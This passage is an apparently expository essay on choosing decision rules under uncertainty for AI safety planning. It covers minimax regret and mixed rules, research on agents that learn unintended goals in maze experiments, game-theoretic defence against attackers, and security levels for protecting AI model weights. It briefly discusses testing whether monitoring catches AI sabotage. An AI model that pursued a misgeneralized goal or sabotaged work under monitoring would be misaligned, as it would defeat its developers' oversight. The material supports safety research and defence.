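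An added option can change how minimax regret ranks the existing options only if it is the best option in some scenario, as Z is in scenario 2. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that minimax regret is immune to the "decoy effect", in which a seller adds a plainly inferior product to make another look attractive. If planners could choose Z, its payoff of 9 is arguably relevant to how badly X does in scenario 2. But if Z is a worldwide halt to AI development that no government would accept, it sets a standard nobody could have met. An official who prefers Y could exploit this by insisting that Z stay on the list, so planners who use minimax regret need to agree on which options are feasible before they calculate regrets.

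Other rules fail different tests. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compares rules by the axioms they satisfy. Maximin breaks one explained in TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010), which requires the choice to stay the same if every option's result in one scenario improves by the same amount. In the nearly hopeless version of the example, lowering all the failure rates in C by 70 points would make maximin switch from C to B, although every project would be as useful as before. Nordbrock's *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (1974) lists eight desirable properties and notes that none of the common rules has them all.

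The choice of rule can greatly affect a decision. In a study of how much a government should spend on infrastructure, Manski found that different rules, applied to the same limited knowledge, could justify either a small government or a large one.

### Absurd scenarios

Maximin and minimax regret also depend on which scenarios planners list. Formal decision theory treats an unlisted scenario as impossible, and these two rules count every listed scenario in full, however unlikely it is.

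Suppose someone adds to the original example a scenario D that everyone would consider less likely than one in a million. The present plan would certainly fail in D, but A's project would lower the chance of failure to 70%. Both rules now fund A. With A's project, the highest chance of failure in any scenario is 80%, compared with 100% for the other projects, and the largest regret is 0.20, compared with 0.30. A planner who minimised expected loss would fund A only if D had a probability of at least about 1.8%.

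If no project could help in D, that scenario would not affect the choice under minimax regret, which would still be to fund C. Maximin would give no guidance, since every option would have the same worst case.

Savage's example of this problem is a manufacturer of paper napkins who has to decide how much to spend on quality control without knowing how the public will react to better or worse napkins. If he applied the minimax rule strictly and allowed for every possible reaction, he would have to leave the napkin business. Savage thought that in practice people use personal probabilities for the public's reaction and the minimax rule for the quality of the product, which they can sample. AI developers could divide their problem similarly, using rough probabilities for what governments will do and a worst-case rule for a safeguard they can test.

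Planners who use these rules still have to decide which scenarios are too absurd to list. Savage would let an investigator leave out opinions that colleagues would agree were "utterly absurd", but that is itself a rough judgment of probability. Planners therefore need a plausibility limit, a bound on how unlikely a scenario may be before they leave it out. A small change in this limit can change the result by adding or removing a single scenario.

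### Mixing a forecast with the worst case

Planners who partly trust their probabilities can combine them with a worst-case rule. In 1951, the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed an early compromise that did not use probabilities. It scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. In the original example, this rule never picks B, whatever the weights, because funding A has the same worst case (an 80% chance of failure) and a better best case (1% instead of 2%). B's project helps only in the middle scenario, which the rule ignores. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains how a few reasonable-looking axioms lead to rules of this kind, and concludes that considering only the extremes is too restrictive.

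A mixed rule can keep the middle scenarios by replacing the best case with the expected result. It gives each option the score

(1 − ε) × expected chance of failure + ε × worst-case chance of failure

and picks the option with the lowest score. The number ε, between 0 and 1, measures how far the planners distrust their probabilities. At 0 the rule minimises expected loss, and at 1 it is maximin.

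In the original example, the expected chance of failure is 9.15% after funding B and 9.4% after funding C, while the worst cases are 80% and 60%. C therefore has the lower score when 0.20 × ε is greater than 0.0025 × (1 − ε), or once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Even slight distrust of the forecast moves the money from B to C. In the nearly hopeless version, funding C has little effect on either part of the score, and ε would have to exceed about 55% for C to score lower. Under the mixed rule, unlike maximin, planners don't spend the whole budget on a one-point improvement unless they have very little faith in their forecast.

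Absurd scenarios remain a problem, though a smaller one. If the planners add D and give it a probability of practically zero, the mixed rule switches from B to A once ε exceeds about 2.7%. The second part of the score does not depend on D's probability, so the planners still need a plausibility limit.

They also need a reason for their value of ε, ideally a track record. If forecasters had practically ruled out the actual outcome in one of every 20 similar cases, an ε of about 5% would be reasonable. Few forecasts about advanced AI have been settled. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that its forecasters inferred by November, but one surprise can't show how often such models fail.

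Planners can also set ε large enough to cover the disagreement among experts they take seriously. Covering the view of an expert who puts C at 20%, B at 25% and A at 55% would require an ε of about 21%.

A forecasting track record supports a choice of ε more than it supports assuming the worst case whenever the forecast fails, because a forecast can fail without the worst scenario occurring. If planners instead assumed that A, B and C were equally likely whenever the forecast failed, C's project would become the better choice only once ε reached about 4.8%, four times the earlier threshold. Assuming the worst case makes more sense when an opponent might exploit the planners' mistakes or when the forecasters are known to underestimate danger.

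### Sets of probabilities

The mixed rule is a special case of a general method in which planners use a set of forecasts instead of one. With ε at 5%, for example, the set contains every forecast that keeps 95% of the original and distributes the other 5% in any way. The option with the lowest score under the mixed rule is the one with the lowest expected chance of failure when each option is judged by the forecast in the set that is worst for it. Economists call this method maxmin expected utility.

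Planners can also build the set directly from expert opinion. Suppose committee members' estimates for C range from 1% to 20%, and they all give B 25% and A the rest. Under the least favourable forecast, with C at 20%, the expected chance of failure is about 20.9% after funding B and 18.1% after funding C. Planners using maxmin expected utility would therefore fund C. They would also fund C if the highest estimate were 8%, because in this example the most pessimistic member's forecast always determines the choice.

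Planners can apply minimax regret to the same set. Under the 1% estimate, funding C instead of B adds 0.0105 to the expected chance of failure. Under the 20% estimate, funding B instead of C adds 0.0275. The regret from funding C is smaller, so planners following the rule would fund C. Between these two projects, the rule favors C when the midpoint of the range is above C's break-even probability of 6.25%. The midpoint is 10.5% here, but if the estimates ran from 1% to 8%, it would be 4.5% and planners would fund B.

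Savage proposed a similar rule for groups and saw two problems with it. First, it is "flagrantly undemocratic" because it ignores how many members hold each opinion. If nine members put C at 1% and one puts it at 20%, the rule still funds C, though their average estimate is 2.9%. Second, members may lie. In a committee whose estimates run from 1% to 8%, the member at 8% would prefer to fund C and could get it funded by claiming to believe 12%, which would raise the midpoint to 6.5%.

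*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) offers a way to take some forecasts more seriously than others. Planners multiply each forecast's regrets by a weight before looking for the largest. If the 1% forecast has a weight of 1, the committee switches from C to B when the weight of the 20% forecast falls below about 0.38. But the members have to agree on the weights, which may be as hard as agreeing on a probability.

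*Choice Structures in Games* (2023) shows that removing an unchosen option can change the choice under minimax regret, even when the rule uses a set of probabilities. Maxmin expected utility ranks the remaining options as before.

### Whether a rough probability is enough

Supporters of expected utility think people give up on probabilities too easily. Savage, who helped to found the modern theory, illustrated this with a bet that internal-combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Nobody in 1954 could give that event a precise probability. At even odds, someone following minimax regret would toss a coin to decide whether to take the bet, but Savage expected his readers to see, from a rough probability alone, that betting against obsolescence was a very sound investment.

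The same reply applies to the mixed rule. At its threshold of 1.2%, the rule treats C as though its probability were about 6.2% instead of 5%. Planners who fear that their forecast understates C could raise C's probability instead. Others could then challenge that probability with evidence more easily than they could challenge an ε that stands for general distrust.

Supporters also cite complete class theorems, which show that, in many settings, any option worth considering would maximise expected welfare under some set of beliefs. From this they conclude that planners might as well use probabilities openly. Manski answers that the theorems don't identify which probabilities are credible, so a planner who lacks a credible forecast can't get one from them.

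Savage allowed some room for minimax regret despite his belief in personal probability. He could imagine a decision in which his own rough probabilities favoured one option but he didn't trust them enough to act on them. He might then choose another option if its largest possible regret was small. His defence depends on that regret being small compared with the regret the alternatives risk. In the original example, funding C limits regret to five percentage points and funding B risks 20, so the defence has some force. It would have much less if the figures were 18 and 20.

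A committee needs these rules only if its members' estimates fall on both sides of the break-even probability. In that case, it must either gather more evidence or adopt a rule for acting without it.

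## Training AI agents on the situations where they do worst

AI developers can test, on a small scale, whether it is better to prepare for the most likely scenario or for the one a plan handles worst. They can train one agent on common situations and another on situations that expose its weaknesses, then test both in the same environment. A planning committee can't make this comparison because it can't live through the same decade twice.

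In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained some agents in simulated mazes on situations drawn by frequency, and others on those where the agent's regret was highest. This is close to a direct test of the two ways of choosing scenarios, although regret counts only the weaknesses that a better agent could avoid.

### A mouse that learns the wrong goal

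The experiment concerned goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Abdel Sadek and colleagues illustrate it with a simulated mouse rewarded for finding cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that has learned "go to the corner" therefore scores almost as well as one that has learned "go to the cheese", and its developers can't tell from the score which goal it has. If someone later puts the cheese elsewhere, the mouse that learned "go to the corner" still runs there efficiently and doesn't find the cheese.

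Mazes with the cheese away from the corner help show which goal the mouse has learned, because seeking the cheese and seeking the corner usually lead to different behaviour in them. Training by frequency includes these mazes only as often as they turn up, whereas training by regret favours mazes in which the mouse earns much less than it could. A mouse that runs to the corner falls short in this way when the cheese is elsewhere, so training by regret should keep giving it such mazes until it learns to go to the cheese.

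### What the theorems prove

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one theorem about each kind of training. Let V(π, M) be the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that an agent with behaviour π earns over a mix of situations M. In each revealing situation, an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly and still fall more than C short of the best possible reward. These situations make up a share α of the training mix and a larger share β of the mix the agent meets in use. Training may stop once its result is within a tolerance ε of the best one.

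The theorem about average performance states that if α ≤ ε, there is a behaviour π for which

V(π, training) ≥ best V(training) − ε

V(π, use) < best V(use) − βC

and which pursues the wrong goal perfectly in use. The proof is short. The wrong goal costs nothing in ordinary situations and at most 1 in revealing ones, so its average cost in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. If 1% of training mazes are revealing and the tolerance is 2%, a mouse that always runs to the corner counts as well trained. If every maze in use is revealing and C is 0.9, it then loses more than 90% of the available reward.

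The other theorem concerns an agent whose largest regret is within ε of the smallest that any agent could achieve. For every mix of situations it might meet in use,

V(π, use) ≥ best V(use) − ε

The agents in this theorem can see the whole situation they are in, so a single agent could in principle act perfectly in every situation. The lowest achievable maximum regret is therefore zero, and an agent whose maximum regret is within ε of zero loses at most ε in any situation, however common that situation becomes. With a tolerance of 2%, the mouse could not ignore the cheese in any situation where it would lose more than 0.02 by doing so.

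The same ε is much stricter in the second theorem. A 2% tolerance on average regret allows complete failure in one maze out of 50, whereas a 2% tolerance on the largest regret rules out serious failure in any maze. The first theorem shows only that a good average score doesn't rule out an agent having learned the wrong goal. Neither theorem shows whether training by frequency will produce such an agent, or whether any training method can meet the stricter standard, so both questions needed an experiment.

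### Three small worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small grid worlds and varied the share of revealing situations in the training mix from 0.001% to 10%. They also tried 0% and 100% for comparison.

| World | Intended goal | Unintended goal | What makes a maze revealing | Share that training by frequency needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | The cheese is elsewhere | About 10% |
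| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | The cheese is off the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | There are 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

The experiments compared training by frequency with two regret-based methods. The first, a replay method, draws random mazes from the same mix, keeps those with the highest estimated regret, and trains the agent on them repeatedly. The second also edits the stored mazes, for instance by moving a wall, to produce similar ones. In the main experiment, the edits never turned an ordinary maze into a revealing one, so both methods had to draw revealing mazes by chance before they could train on them repeatedly.

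The researchers ran each method with two estimates of regret. The realistic estimate subtracted the agent's recent average score in a maze from the highest score it had achieved there. The idealised estimate replaced that highest score with the maximum possible score, which the researchers could calculate because the mazes were simple.

Regret-based training usually needed far fewer revealing mazes than training by frequency. When the cheese was normally in the corner, every regret-based version worked with 1% revealing mazes, and some worked with less, while training by frequency needed about 10%. The editing method with the idealised estimate worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share of revealing mazes the researchers tried. With the realistic estimate, however, it did worse than training by frequency in the world of keys and chests.

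In the dish world, training by frequency eventually succeeded with longer training when 0.1% of mazes were revealing. At lower shares, it was still less reliable after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based versions were after 200 million.

The exact thresholds depend on how the researchers built the worlds. In the dish world, they gave the agent six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, which biased it towards the dish. When they gave it one copy of each, training by frequency worked fairly well even with few revealing mazes.

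Regret-based training did not noticeably hurt performance in ordinary mazes, where agents trained by any of these methods did well in both cheese worlds. It took almost twice as much computing time, about 80 minutes a run instead of 40. If revealing mazes stay at 1% after deployment, a mouse with the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average, so training by frequency is enough. The extra computing time is worthwhile if the mix of mazes may change.

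Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried maximin training, which selects the mazes where the agent earns least, even if no agent could earn more. In the corner world, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the mazes this method stored under most training mixes, compared with about 18% of ordinary random mazes. Agents trained this way performed badly even in ordinary mazes.

### Errors in estimating regret

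The failure with keys and chests came from estimating regret using the agent's best past score instead of the best possible score. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a maze but has never opened more than one, and now averages 0.8. Its regret is about 2.2, but the estimate is only 0.2. The mazes that revealed the agent's worst weakness had few chests, so it seldom scored high in them by luck, and the estimate made the weakness look minor. Editing then made things worse by filling the store with variations on the wrong mazes.

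In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) compared two common estimates of regret with an agent's results on 2,500 maps in a robot-navigation simulation. The estimates correlated more closely with how often the agent succeeded than with how much it could still learn. Methods designed to target an agent's weaknesses were therefore training it much of the time on maps it had already mastered. Regret itself worked well in settings simple enough to calculate it exactly.

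Rutherford and colleagues proposed selecting situations by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. They reasoned that p is the chance that the agent will have a success to learn from, and 1 − p is how much it can still improve. In four simulated settings, this method beat selecting by regret estimates, including in tests on each agent's own worst maps. The formula is also the slope of the logistic curve. A trainer can measure p by running the agent many times, but a planner has to guess it.

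The formula could fail badly against goal misgeneralization. Suppose a mouse that runs to the corner bumps into the cheese on the way in 1% of revealing mazes. The formula gives the revealing mazes a score of 0.0099, almost the lowest possible, although the mouse's regret there is close to 1. A 1% success rate alone doesn't show whether a task is nearly impossible or a capable agent is pursuing the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had tested this way of selecting situations against goal misgeneralization.

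In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness using mazes in which a locked door sometimes blocks the only route, so the agent has to fetch a key first. Few random mazes require the key, and those are the hardest to learn. Selecting mazes by p(1 − p) did poorly, and the replay method with the older regret estimates did very poorly.

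Mead and colleagues' new estimate identifies moments when the agent predicted a better result than it went on to get. It improved every regret-based method they tried. They also built a generator that draws each maze as the agent explores it. This generator did best in the key mazes, and its lead grew as the mazes got larger, but it took about four times as long to train. They measured whether agents could solve the mazes, so their results don't show whether the new estimate prevents agents from learning the wrong goal.

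### Regret that training cannot reduce

Even a perfect measure of regret can mislead a trainer. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze with a reward of 1 at one end of the crossbar and a penalty of 1 at the other. The agent can't see which end is which, so it can only guess, and it averages 0. An agent that knew which end had the reward would earn 1. The guessing agent's regret is therefore 1, and practice can't lower it.

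Ordinary mazes in the same training mix give a reward of at most 0.9, so regret in them cannot exceed 0.9. A trainer who always picks the highest regret will keep choosing T-shaped mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and neglect the ordinary mazes it could still learn from. In the experiment, regret-based training came to choose T-shaped mazes almost exclusively, and its agents did badly in ordinary ones.

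In a simpler test, an agent has to pull the one correct lever out of 64. Sometimes it can see which lever is correct, and sometimes it has to guess, with stakes ten times as high. Guessing leaves a regret of about 19.7, while pulling a wrong lever when the answer is visible leaves a regret of 2. Standard regret-based training therefore had agents practise guessing, and they failed even when they could see the answer.

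To address this, Beukman and colleagues train the agent in rounds. Once the agent has done as well as it can on the highest-regret situations, the trainer freezes its behaviour there and sets aside those situations, along with any the agent can't tell apart from them. The trainer then finds the highest-regret situations among the rest and repeats the process. Beukman and colleagues prove that later rounds keep the original limit on regret and never raise the largest regret among the remaining situations. Agents trained this way pulled the correct lever whenever they could see it.

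The researchers designed these experiments to make learning stall, and they say stalling had not been a major problem in many earlier tests, partly because the usual estimates of regret are inaccurate. More accurate estimates, which were clearly needed in the world of keys and chests, could therefore make stalling more common. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee also weakens when agents can't see everything. The permitted loss is then ε plus the unavoidable regret in the worst mix of situations, minus the unavoidable regret in the mix the agent meets in use.

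### Language models and the order of training

Developers of language models face similar problems when choosing practice questions. In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) prove that most existing reinforcement learning methods can't learn from questions that a model always or never answers correctly. Favouring questions with a high p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly, made models more accurate and could cut the number of training steps to a third. *Frontier Learning* (2026) also trains models at the edge of their ability. On the hard version of one puzzle, its model reached 47.2% accuracy, while no competing method exceeded 18.2%.

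According to *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), questions that a model almost always answers correctly can still produce instructive failures, but ordinary sampling rarely finds them. The paper proposes starting the model partway through a failed attempt, which makes these failures easier to study. Like the other language-model studies, it measures how well models solve problems and doesn't test which goals they learn.

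The order in which an agent meets revealing situations may also matter. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find a coloured shape in a maze, then retrained many of them to find a different one. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward. If this holds for larger systems, developers who add revealing situations only at the end of training may not fully remove a goal the agent learned earlier.

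### What carries over to planning

The experiment supports looking for rare situations that would show whether a plan works for the reason its designers think it does. A company's monitoring may look effective because it catches sabotage or because nobody has attempted any. Its ordinary record would look much the same either way, as the mouse's score did. A staged attempt at sabotage would help show which explanation is right.

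But the trainers had advantages that planners usually lack. They could generate as many revealing mazes as they wanted and score each one correctly, because the mouse either reached the cheese or didn't. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both as assumptions and warn that real reward functions may be wrong in unusual cases. A company that stages a cyberattack on itself can often score its defences fairly well, but when a government holds an exercise to prepare for a dispute over advanced AI, the participants may disagree about which response was best.

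Finding the rare situation is also harder for planners. When the training mix contained no revealing mazes, the replay method had none to replay. The editing method could still succeed, but only if the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese. Planners who study only past incidents have the same limitation as the replay method. They can also alter those incidents, but they have to know which details to change, and nobody may have thought of the one that matters.

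Planners can also make the same error as in the world of keys and chests. If no organisation has ever handled a certain kind of emergency well, a plan will compare favourably with the best past response, so its regret will seem small. The planners may conclude that more work would achieve little, even though nobody has yet found a good response.

Planners also can't expect the smallest possible regret to be zero. An agent that sees the whole maze can learn to go to the cheese wherever it is, without getting worse at reaching the corner when the cheese is there. Planners with a limited budget have to give up protection in one scenario to gain it in another. In the example with scenarios A, B and C, even the best choice of a single project left a regret of 0.05, so minimax regret couldn't provide the nearly perfect performance everywhere that the theorem guarantees for the agent in the maze.

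Regret is also a poor measure of harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that falling short of the best possible result need not be harmful. Suppose a situation would be worth 10 with no AI system involved. If the best system could raise that to 20 and the actual one raises it to 12, regret is 8 and people are still better off. If no system could improve on 10 and the actual one lowers it to 2, regret is again 8, but the system has destroyed most of the original value. A trainer or planner who ranked these two situations by regret alone would treat them as equally urgent. Marklund and colleagues propose measuring harm against the value without the system.

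## Opponents who look for the weak point

Unlike the trainers in the maze experiments, who searched for an agent's weaknesses to correct them, a thief or a hostile government searches for weaknesses to exploit. Attackers who find one target well protected can switch to another, so the probability of an attack on each target depends on the defence. Past attacks therefore show planners only how attackers responded to the defences of the time. The record of past earthquakes, by contrast, stays useful after engineers strengthen some buildings, because the work doesn't change where earthquakes occur.

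### A game with two targets

Suppose a defender has one unit of protection to divide between a port worth 10 and a warehouse worth 4. An attacker can see the split and will strike once. The attacker gains the target's value multiplied by its unprotected share, and the defender loses the same amount. If the port gets a share p of the protection, the attacker can gain 10(1 − p) there. The warehouse gets the other 1 − p, which leaves a share p of it unprotected, so the attacker can gain 4p there.

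The attacker will take whichever gain is larger. Moving protection to the port lowers the gain there and raises it at the warehouse, so the defender does best when the two are equal:

10(1 − p) = 4p

This gives p = 10/14, or about 71%. The warehouse gets 29%, and the attacker gains about 2.9 at either target. Any other split would raise the attacker's gain at one of the targets. An equal split, for example, would raise it to 5 at the port.

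Now suppose that 10% of past attacks hit the port and 90% hit the warehouse, and that the defender divides the protection in the same proportions. The attacker strikes the port and gains 10 × 0.9 = 9. Basing the defence on past attacks therefore guarantees that the next one hits the port, even though few earlier ones did.

If the losses came from accidental fires instead, the record would be a good guide. With 10% of fires at the port and 90% at the warehouse, the expected loss from a fire would be 0.10 × 10(1 − p) + 0.90 × 4p = 1 + 2.6p. This is lowest when p is zero, meaning the warehouse gets all the protection.

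| Share for port and warehouse | Expected loss from a fire | Loss to an attacker who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% and 100% | 1.0 | 10 |
| 10% and 90% | 1.3 | 9 |
| 71% and 29% | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, worked out the general rule for many sites, assuming that each extra unit of protection at a site reduces the damage there by the same amount. The defender should concentrate resources on the sites where they achieve most if the threat is chance, but spread them to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites if the threat is an opponent. Both rules differ from the common practice of dividing resources in proportion to risk, and the proportional split is not the best choice in either column of the table.

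### Estimates that an attacker can defeat

The US Department of Homeland Security took its early methods for assessing terrorism risk from the study of nuclear reactor accidents. Its usual formula multiplied the probability of an attack by the probability that it would succeed and by the consequences. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued that the formula fails when attackers do their own research.

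They imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who has seen the ranking might choose the middle one, expecting strong defences against the top two and thinking the bottom two too hard. The ranking would then be wrong because the experts made it. A less confident attacker might treat the same list as advice and try whichever attack the experts thought most likely to succeed. The experts would then be right even if they had ranked the attacks at random.

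Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attack has a 30% chance of success against one city and a 60% chance against another, labeled north and south here for clarity. A successful attack on an undefended city would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 in one city or to 200,000 in both. The south looks like the obvious target, so the defender might protect only the south.

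But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether the southern attack would work. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, and the attacker would then go north. Protecting only the south saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Protecting both cities saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

If the attacker can't learn anything useful, the attack always targets the south, and protecting both cities saves only 480,000 lives. So protecting both is better only if the chance that the attacker can find out is above 62.5%. The defender still needs to estimate a probability, but now it is the probability that the attacker can find out.

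If defenders can't estimate that either, Brown and Cox recommend that they list the attack probabilities that fit what they know and pick the defence with the smallest maximum expected loss. In the example, this means protecting both cities, which limits expected deaths to 144,000. Protecting only the south could result in 342,000 expected deaths if the attacker could investigate both cities and chose the north whenever both attacks would work.

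One of their conclusions does not follow from their numbers. They say the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both cities, because the attacker will sometimes give up. The chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%, but every attack would then succeed, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%.

Records of past attacks can also mislead when different attackers prefer different methods. Brown and Cox invented these success rates to show how:

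| Attackers | Type 1 attacks that succeeded | Type 2 attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed about twice as often with type 2 attacks as with type 1. But a defender who saw only the bottom row would think type 1 attacks were four times as likely to succeed, and would strengthen the defences against them. If the new defences pushed attackers towards type 2, each group's success rate would roughly double.

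An increase in successful attacks doesn't necessarily mean more damage, though. The example doesn't explain why elite attackers nearly always chose the type at which they succeeded less often, but one explanation is that a successful type 1 attack does more damage. If it did 1.9 times as much, both groups would have been choosing sensibly, and pushing the elite attackers to type 2 would slightly reduce the damage they did. Attackers who have already picked their best option generally do worse when a defender forces them to change.

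### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

A defender can also divide protection over time. A defender with one guard could send the guard to the port on a randomly chosen 71% of days, so that an attacker would know the odds but not where the guard would be on a given day.

The police at Los Angeles International Airport began scheduling vehicle checkpoints in this way in August 2007, using a program called ARMOR, and extended it to dog patrols that November. Previously, they had run one checkpoint a day in a repeating order, which a patient observer could learn. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR's model as a game in which the police commit to a set of odds and the attacker studies them before choosing a target. The model includes the chance of catching an attacker on each road, the damage an attacker could do from there,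 and several types of attacker, from amateurs to well-funded terrorists.

In one illustration, the police can staff two of three checkpoints, and one of the three protects little of value. The program might choose the two valuable checkpoints 70% of the time and pair each of them with the minor one 15% of the time. Each valuable checkpoint would then be staffed 85% of the time and the minor one 30%. If the minor checkpoint were never staffed, attackers would know to use that road.

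In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) gathered the evidence on whether ARMOR worked. Some of them had helped develop it. In the model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six teams sent to terminals chosen at random with equal odds. This is a large saving if attackers behave as the model assumes and the experts estimated each target's value correctly.

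Laboratory experiments tested the assumptions about behaviour. People played a game in which they tried to steal treasure from pirates, and were paid according to how well they did. ARMOR's schedules did better than schedules with equal odds in every version of the game, whether the players knew everything about the pirates' strategy or nothing. Although the players were not terrorists, the result suggests that the method doesn't depend on opponents being perfectly rational or well informed.

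The evidence from the airport itself is weaker. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints, including 22 guns in one car. Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging but not conclusive. They had no comparable figures from before ARMOR, and a larger budget had also allowed the police to run several checkpoints at once. People who carry guns to an airport may also have no plan to attack it. Nobody could measure deterrence, because that would require counting the attacks that people decided not to make.

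### Attackers who don't choose so carefully

The 71/29 split protects against an attacker who sees the defence and picks the best target. Some attackers can't see the defence or don't care about it. If an attacker always went for the port because it was famous, the defender could put all the protection there and lose nothing. If attackers kept hitting the warehouse out of habit, the defender should rely on the record of past attacks to predict what they would do.

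The defender may not know which kind of attacker to expect. Suppose the attacker studies the defence with probability q and otherwise follows the old pattern of 10% and 90%. Protecting only the warehouse leads to an expected loss of 10q + 1(1 − q), while the 71/29 split loses about 2.9 in either case. The split is better once q exceeds about 21%. This threshold is fairly low because ignoring a careful opponent adds about 7.1 to the loss, while preparing for one who never comes adds about 1.9.

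Deterrence can make the split more valuable still. If an attack cost the attacker 3 in money and risk, the gain of 2.9 under the split would not justify attacking, while the past-frequency defence would still leave a net gain of 6. In Pita and colleagues' model of the airport, one type of attacker gave up once the police had two checkpoints. Brown and Cox add that defenders can sometimes deter attackers by revealing credible information about their defences, which would have no effect on an earthquake. But Taylor and colleagues point out that some people may attack no matter what they stand to lose.

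### Security levels for AI models

AI companies have to protect their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that largely determine what a model can do. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed five security levels and defined each by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | One of the measures it adds |
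|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Compulsory reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in most of their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network |

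To decide what belonged in each level, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to an armed break-in. They rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker on a scale of 1 to 5. They generally placed a defence in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it blocks. Eight of the methods are probably beyond criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that prepared only for ordinary crime could overlook them.

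RAND had good reason not to rely on the frequency of known attacks, because advanced attackers often go undetected for years. Many of the national security experts also said that most of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A count of detected attacks would therefore leave out many of the most dangerous ones. RAND also warns that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. For example, strong encryption is little help if an employee with access takes a bribe.

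The ratings are still judgments, and the experts agreed less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which gives companies a target but doesn't show that any of them has reached it.

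In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to make attackers with fewer resources more capable. A company that meets Security Level 3 today may therefore need stronger defences against the same criminal group in a few years.

RAND's levels describe what it would take to stop a given attacker, but companies still have to decide which attackers to prepare for. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to research secrets, which a thief might learn from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It also leaves that choice open. To choose a level, a company has to consider who is likely to attack and how much harm a theft would do, so it can't avoid probabilities altogether.

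Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, refers to RAND's security levels mainly in its recommendations for the whole industry. It says that security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" will probably be necessary once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, or can automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 unilaterally. It plans to keep its protections against the weapons risk at least as strong as they are now, and to fund ambitious security research as AI research becomes automated.

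An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) judged one of the company's security standards by how well it protected model weights from non-state attackers. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the old policy also committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind.

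The two-target game offers some support for an industry-wide standard, for a different reason. Suppose two companies have equally useful models, one 90% protected and the other 20%. A thief will go to the second company, so raising the first company's protection to 99% will not make the public any safer. A company trying to prevent a global catastrophe can't count an attack diverted elsewhere as a success, the way an airport can. The argument for a standard is much weaker if the first company's model is far ahead, because the thief then has no good substitute.

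Anthropic would base its security on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Companies or states bound by one would not have to treat each other as threats. Exempting them would save effort if outsiders could enforce the rules, but otherwise it relies on predicting that capable rivals will choose not to steal.

### Training and the trained model

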